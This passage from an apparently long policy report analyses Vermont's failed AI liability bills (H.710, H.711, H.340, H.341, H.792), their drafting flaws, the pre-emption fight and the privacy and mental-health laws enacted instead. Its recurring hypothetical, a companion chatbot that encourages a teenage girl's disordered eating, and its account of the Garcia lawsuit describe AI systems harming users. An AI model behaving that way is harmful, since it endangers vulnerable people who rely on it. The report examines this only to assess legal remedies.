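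If the AI company had tested the model and disclosed the risks, it would have relied on the rebuttable presumption. The girl's lawyers could have responded with evidence such as internal test results showing that the model often encouraged eating disorders. The company might also have blamed the personality that the start-up gave the chatbot. It is hard to prove which company's choices led to a particular reply, and the bill did not make that easier.

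Both defences could have succeeded, leaving the girl with no claim under H.711. Much would have depended on the instructions, which the AI company would have written. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto the businesses that buy from them. A developer could have done something similar with its instructions by forbidding so many uses that almost any deployer would violate them.

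Families have since brought cases like this under existing law. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a chatbot. Garcia's claims include negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. People harmed by chatbots can therefore get into court without a law like H.711, but the bill would still have helped them by stating that developers owe a duty of care for psychological harm, which lawyers must otherwise argue case by case.

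### Problems in the drafting

Under its statement of intent, H.711 was not meant to cover small businesses using off-the-shelf AI products according to their terms of use. But none of the operative clauses, which create the duties, exempted them. Courts can use a statement of intent to interpret an unclear clause, but the filing duty was clear. It applied to each deployer of an inherently dangerous system, including the Montpelier bakery. A judge might have excused the bakery anyway, but a cautious lawyer would have told it to file. The Center's framework avoids the problem by excluding small businesses from its definition of a deployer.

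The bill also leaves unclear whether following the developer's instructions would have excused a missing assessment. Suppose the Burlington start-up had followed every instruction but never filed an assessment. The bill's literal wording would have protected it from any finding that it had violated the new rules, including the filing rule. But the filing duty would then have meant little for the many deployers that use products as instructed, so a court might have limited the protection to claims of careless use. Even then, the girl would have had to show that the missing assessment harmed her, perhaps by arguing that writing one would have made the start-up notice how many of its users were teenagers.

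The presumption of reasonable care had a similar flaw. To qualify for it, a company had to comply with the bill's provisions, which included the duty of reasonable care itself. A judge would presumably have ignored the circularity and looked at the other duties. But one of these required developers to reduce foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", which is more than reasonable care demands, so a developer could have had to exceed that standard to qualify for the presumption.

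### The argument over breadth

The case for broad duties is that harm doesn't depend on a model's size. The Center for Humane Technology points out that people can use much smaller and less capable models in dangerous ways. It also argues that developers know the most about their systems and can prevent harm at the lowest cost, while the businesses and consumers who use them now bear much of the risk. The companion chatbot example supports broad duties because a small model could have given the girl the same advice, and a rule limited to the largest models would not have covered it.

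Lyons (2025) opposes this kind of law in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. Lyons argues that the law should address a harm in the same way whatever tool caused it, and that special rules for AI favor large companies, which can afford to comply. The article discusses Colorado's act, not H.711, but the point about cost applies more strongly to the Vermont bill, which covered so many harmless tools. For example, software that lets a driver change the radio station by voice would have been high-risk because it is AI in a vehicle.

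This breadth would have caused far fewer problems under the duty of care than under the filing rules. The care that counts as reasonable depends on the danger, so the bakery would have had to do almost nothing beyond reading the cake descriptions before printing them. The filing rules did not adjust to the danger in the same way. If 2,000 Vermont businesses had used the same chatbot, the Division could have received 2,000 assessments of it, mostly from people who knew nothing about how it worked. The Division would have learned more from a single filing by the chatbot's developer.

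## Why did neither bill advance, and what became of their ideas?

The last recorded action on H.710 and H.711 is their referral to the House commerce committee on 9 January 2024. The Vermont Legislature lists no meetings, witnesses or documents for H.710, and its page for H.711 lists no meetings. There is therefore no recorded testimony on either bill from Attorney General Charity Clark, from industry or from anyone else. Both bills lapsed when the two-year session ended. (Vermont reuses bill numbers. The H.710 that Governor Phil Scott vetoed in June 2026 was an unrelated energy bill, as Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes renewable energy bill H.710 and mental health literacy bill H.817* (2026) makes clear.)

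In the record of the two bills, neither Priestley nor Michael Marcotte, the Republican who chaired the committee, explains why the bills stalled. The reasons have to be inferred from what else the committee was doing and how similar bills fared.

### The competing privacy bill

That winter the committee was busy with H.121, a data privacy bill that Marcotte sponsored and Priestley championed. The Vermont Legislature's *House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development* (2024) lists witness papers for eleven days between 1 February and 15 March 2024. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, sent comments, as did consumer and health organisations. The Attorney General's Office had suggested wording the year before. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator whose drafts H.710 drew on, supplied three papers in February, all about privacy law. None of the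 listed titles mentions AI.

The best-supported explanation is that H.710 and H.711 had to compete for legislators' time. They were introduced in the second year of the session, four months before it ended, and their lead sponsor was also working on H.121, a data privacy bill with a much better chance. The Record's *Vermont governor rejects state's tough data privacy bill* reports that H.121 passed the House by 139 votes to 3. General hostility to regulation is a poor explanation, because the committee that produced H.121, one of the strictest privacy bills in the country, was evidently willing to regulate technology companies.

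H.121 also showed the opposition H.711 would have faced later. It would have let people sue companies in some circumstances. The committee received a legal clinic's report on that provision in February and a letter about it from Vermont organisations in March. Lawmakers passed the bill on 10 May, the last day of the session. Scott vetoed it on 13 June, objecting that private lawsuits would make Vermont "a national outlier", as Foley & Lardner's *Vermont Governor Vetoes Data Privacy Act* (2024) reports. Advertising groups had asked for the veto, arguing that such lawsuits would benefit "opportunistic trial lawyers", according to MediaPost's *Vermont Senate Fails To Override Governor's Veto Of Privacy Bill*.

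The House voted 128 to 17 to override Governor Scott's veto of H.121. The Senate voted 14 to 15, six short of the 20 votes it needed, according to EPIC's *Vermont Senate Fails to Override Vermont Data Privacy Act Veto* (2024). In the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (2024), Clark said she was "extremely disappointed" and complained that Scott's administration had been almost entirely absent from years of work on the bill. Her remarks are about privacy and don't mention the AI bills.

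The veto came too late to have stopped H.711 in committee. Members may still have expected Scott to object to private lawsuits, which Miller (2024) reported in May were already one of his main concerns. H.711's lawsuit provision was also broader than the vetoed bill's, since any consumer harmed by a violation could have sued. But H.710 also stalled, even though it left enforcement to the Attorney General, so the dispute over lawsuits can explain at most why H.711 didn't advance.

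### Breadth and industry resistance

According to Miller, Scott also objected to H.121's "expansive definitions", which he thought would burden small and mid-sized businesses. H.711 was more open to that complaint, since its filing duty would have covered even a bakery with a chatbot. Priestley exempted small businesses when she reintroduced the bill. That change suggests she had heard the objection or expected it, but nobody on the committee is on record as calling either bill too broad.

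Almost all the evidence of industry resistance comes from H.121. BSA's January 2024 comment on the AI bills was partly favorable, and companies had little reason to fight bills that never got a hearing. Industry opposition would probably have mattered a great deal if the committee had taken up H.711, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the committee didn't.

### H.340 and H.341

Priestley tried again in February 2025 with two new bills, each with eight co-sponsors, again none of them Republicans. The Vermont Legislature's *H.340* (2025) covered the same subject as H.710 but was much stricter. It would have made it unlawful to use or sell a system that produced algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, however careful the company had been, whereas H.710 would have required only reasonable care. It also dropped the word "unjustified" from the definition of algorithmic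 discrimination, so the vendor of the tenant-screening program would have had a harder time defending a gap in scores that came from real arrears.

H.340 would also have required an outside audit of the screening program before the landlord first used it, six months later, and at least every 18 months after that. The auditor could not have done other work for the company in the previous year. If the audit found discrimination, the vendor would have had to stop selling the program until another audit showed the problem was gone. All audits would have gone to the Attorney General and into a public database.

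A rejected applicant would have received the reasons for the decision and could have appealed to a trained person who had no part in it. The applicant could also have used the remedies in Vermont's consumer protection law, including private lawsuits. H.340 left out H.710's rules on generative AI.

Independent audits would have addressed a weakness of H.710, which relied on companies to assess themselves. But anyone who found H.710 too demanding would have liked H.340 even less, because it had no exemption for small businesses and made the landlord with 30 employees jointly responsible for the audits unless he and the vendor agreed otherwise in their contract.

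H.341 stayed much closer to its predecessor, H.711. The Vermont General Assembly's text shows three main additions:

- It exempted any small business, as the federal Small Business Administration defines one.
- It let the Attorney General issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information, on reasonable suspicion of a violation. Companies could withhold trade secrets but had to say that they were doing so.
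- It covered AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out tasks on their own for a user or for another AI system, by counting them as generative AI.

H.711 had covered too many harmless businesses. H.341 would have exempted some of them, including the Montpelier bakery, but it would also have exempted some risky businesses. The 40-person start-up with the companion chatbot would probably have been exempt, because the federal limits are generous in many industries. The girl in Rutland would then have had a claim only against the AI company that built the underlying model, and nobody would have filed a safety assessment of the chatbot unless a court decided that the AI company was also a deployer.

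Each bill had one listed hearing, on 1 April 2025, and Priestley was the only witness. The agenda (Vermont Legislature, 2026) allotted five minutes to H.340 and ten to H.341, on an afternoon when sponsors were also introducing bills on towed vehicles and unemployment compensation. That was enough time to describe the bills to colleagues, but far too little to examine them.

### H.792 and product liability

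The third attempt, the Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (January 2026), would no longer have required assessments before release or reports to the Division of Artificial Intelligence. Instead, it treated generative and "high-impact" AI systems as products and set out when a person harmed by one could recover damages. The Center for Humane Technology had come to favor the same approach.

An injured person would have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the product's design, its warnings, or an express warranty. For a design claim, she would have needed to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative design would have reduced it without making the product much less useful. A developer would not have had to warn of an obvious danger. For a warranty claim, she would have needed to show that she relied on a specific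 factual promise about safety that turned out to be false.

The companion chatbot fits H.792's rules well, because the bill's list of high-impact uses included "synthetic relationships", in which a system imitates human interaction and emotion. The girl's lawyers could have argued that a filter for talk of skipping meals was a practical alternative design. The AI company would have had difficulty replying that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumed that dangers are not obvious to anyone under 18. As under H.711, the start-up would have counted as a developer if it had substantially changed the model.

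Both companies could have sought a safe harbour, a rebuttable presumption that the product was not defective. To earn it, the AI company would have needed to test the model, reduce and disclose its foreseeable risks, and keep a data sheet on its training and testing for the Attorney General. If minors were likely to use the product, it would also have had to assess the effect on their development. The start-up would have needed a risk management policy. H.792 excluded deployers with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, so a 40-person company would have been exempt from the deployer rules until its product reached 10,000 users.

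One clause had a serious drafting error. Read literally, it required the injured person to prove that the developer had accounted for foreseeable misuse, when the drafters surely meant to require proof that it had not. A court could probably have worked around the error, but a committee hearing would have been the place to fix it.

H.792 would have spared 2,000 businesses from each filing an assessment of the same chatbot, but the state would have lost its chance to learn about risks before anyone was hurt. The safe harbour would have encouraged companies to test, but a company willing to risk a lawsuit could have skipped testing.

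H.792 had 18 sponsors, including the committee's vice chair, Edye Graning. The Vermont Legislature's page showed no meetings in the first weeks after the House referred the bill on 28 January 2026. BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) marks H.341 as dead on 29 May 2026, when the session closed. H.340 and H.792 would have lapsed at the same time. *Data Privacy, Technology and AI* (2026), a review by the Vermont law firm Downs Rachlin Martin, lists neither among the session's new AI laws.

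### The dispute over federal pre-emption

While these bills were pending, Congress and then the president tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, a House budget measure proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Clark led a bipartisan letter from 40 attorneys general opposing the ban, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*. She called AI "a new frontier for consumer protection" and named elections, scams and data privacy as her concerns. The letter defended states' power to pass and enforce AI laws but did not endorse H.340 or H.341.

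Four days later, Marcotte and Priestley signed a similar letter, in which the leaders of two Vermont House committees told the state's members of Congress of their "strong opposition" to the ban (James, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). So Marcotte, who chaired the committee that had not advanced Priestley's bills, still wanted Vermont to be free to pass laws like them. Congress dropped the ban from the budget law.

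President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The committee discussed the order on 23 January 2026 (machine-made transcript, Golden Dome VT, 2026). Rik Sehgal, the legislature's lawyer, advised that an executive order cannot override state law by itself and that Vermont would have a good case. He also warned that a lawsuit could take years and that Vermont needed the money. One member, Jonathan Cooper, put the state's share at about $230 million. Roughly half was for building broadband lines and so apparently safe, but he wasn't sure how much of the rest was at risk.

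Two outside witnesses urged the committee to continue. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, noted that the order named only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which helps state legislators write AI bills, thought the order was meant to cause confusion during the 2026 sessions and was very unlikely to be used against Vermont. He recommended product liability as an area of settled state authority, and H.792 reached the committee five days later.

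The order affected how members wrote bills. Priestley said that a chatbot bill before the committee left "artificial intelligence" undefined partly to avoid the order. But the discussion shows little sign that the order deterred members. Graning said that Vermont was already far behind in regulating these technologies, and Michael Boutin, who worried about holding back progress, said he would protect children from AI regardless of the order. Marcotte wanted common definitions that other House committees could use in their own AI bills. The order can't explain what happened in 2024, and it seems a weak explanation for 2026 too.

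### What Vermont enacted instead

Some narrower ideas did become law. H.710 had a clause on synthetic images, and in 2024 Vermont extended its ban on sharing sexually explicit images without consent to digitally altered ones. VPIRG's *S.23, An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* attributes the change to Act 161 of that year. The wording probably didn't come from H.710, because the Attorney General's Office had proposed it for a different bill, H.878, in an April 2024 draft titled *Disclosure of sexually explicit images without consent*. S.23, from the following session, requires a disclosure on deceptive synthetic media shown within 90 days of an election, whereas H.710 would have required labels on AI-generated content far more generally.

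The largest new law was S.71, a second attempt at data privacy, which Scott signed on 16 June 2026. The hearing list in the Vermont Legislature's *S.71 (Act 145)* (2026) shows that the House commerce committee worked on the bill on 17 days that April and May, and that Maroney was among the witnesses. By comparison, H.340 and H.341 had received a total of fifteen minutes.

S.71 contains milder versions of several of H.710's ideas. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that companies must write impact assessments when they use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data, for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. People can question the result of this profiling and, if feasible, learn the reason for it. In housing cases, they can also correct wrong data and have the decision reconsidered. A company's testing for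 bias, or its failure to test, will count as evidence in discrimination claims under state law.

S.71 may help the rejected tenant less than it appears to. It generally applies to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 Vermont consumers, or the sensitive data of 3,000, or that offer the data of 3,000 for sale, so it would almost certainly not cover the landlord with 30 employees. It might not cover the vendor either, because it exempts reports on a person's credit or character that comply with federal credit reporting law, and tenant-screening reports often fall under that law. Downs Rachlin Martin also lists employment data among the exemptions, which would exclude most hiring software. S.71 therefore leaves out much of what H.710 was written to cover.

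Only the Attorney General can enforce S.71, which takes effect in 2028. In *Data Privacy Bill Advances with Significant Changes Following Intense Debate* (2026), the Vermont Chamber took credit for moving the bill away from House proposals that would have made Vermont "a significant national outlier". Scott had used nearly the same phrase in 2024. According to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026), the privacy group and Consumer Reports had urged lawmakers to vote against the final bill because they thought it was too weak. Lawmakers added a statement that they would consider allowing private lawsuits if the Attorney General did not get enough money to enforce the law.

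Broader AI rules had little success even as parts of other bills. Downs Rachlin Martin report that lawmakers removed AI and chatbot provisions from H.211, a bill on data brokers, and dropped a proposed two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools. H.814, which Scott signed in May, mainly recognises people's rights over their own brain data and extends the state's AI advisory council to 2030. It imposes no duties on developers, but the council must report by 15 January 2027 on what further laws are needed, including on AI in health insurance decisions.

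H.816 goes further in one small area, mental health services. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies from offering these services to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may still use AI tools if they review and approve the services. Lynn Currier of the state's social workers' association, who campaigned for the bill, told VTDigger (*What's AI's place in mental health care*, 2026) that the main aim was to prohibit independent "AI therapy bots".

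People harmed by a violation of H.816 can sue under the consumer protection law. Scott had objected to private lawsuits in 2024, but he signed H.816 and a genetic privacy law that also allows them. He may have minded them less in laws that affect few businesses. H.816 would help the girl in Rutland only if the start-up's chatbot was offering therapy. A company that sold its chatbot purely as a friend would have a good argument that the law doesn't apply.
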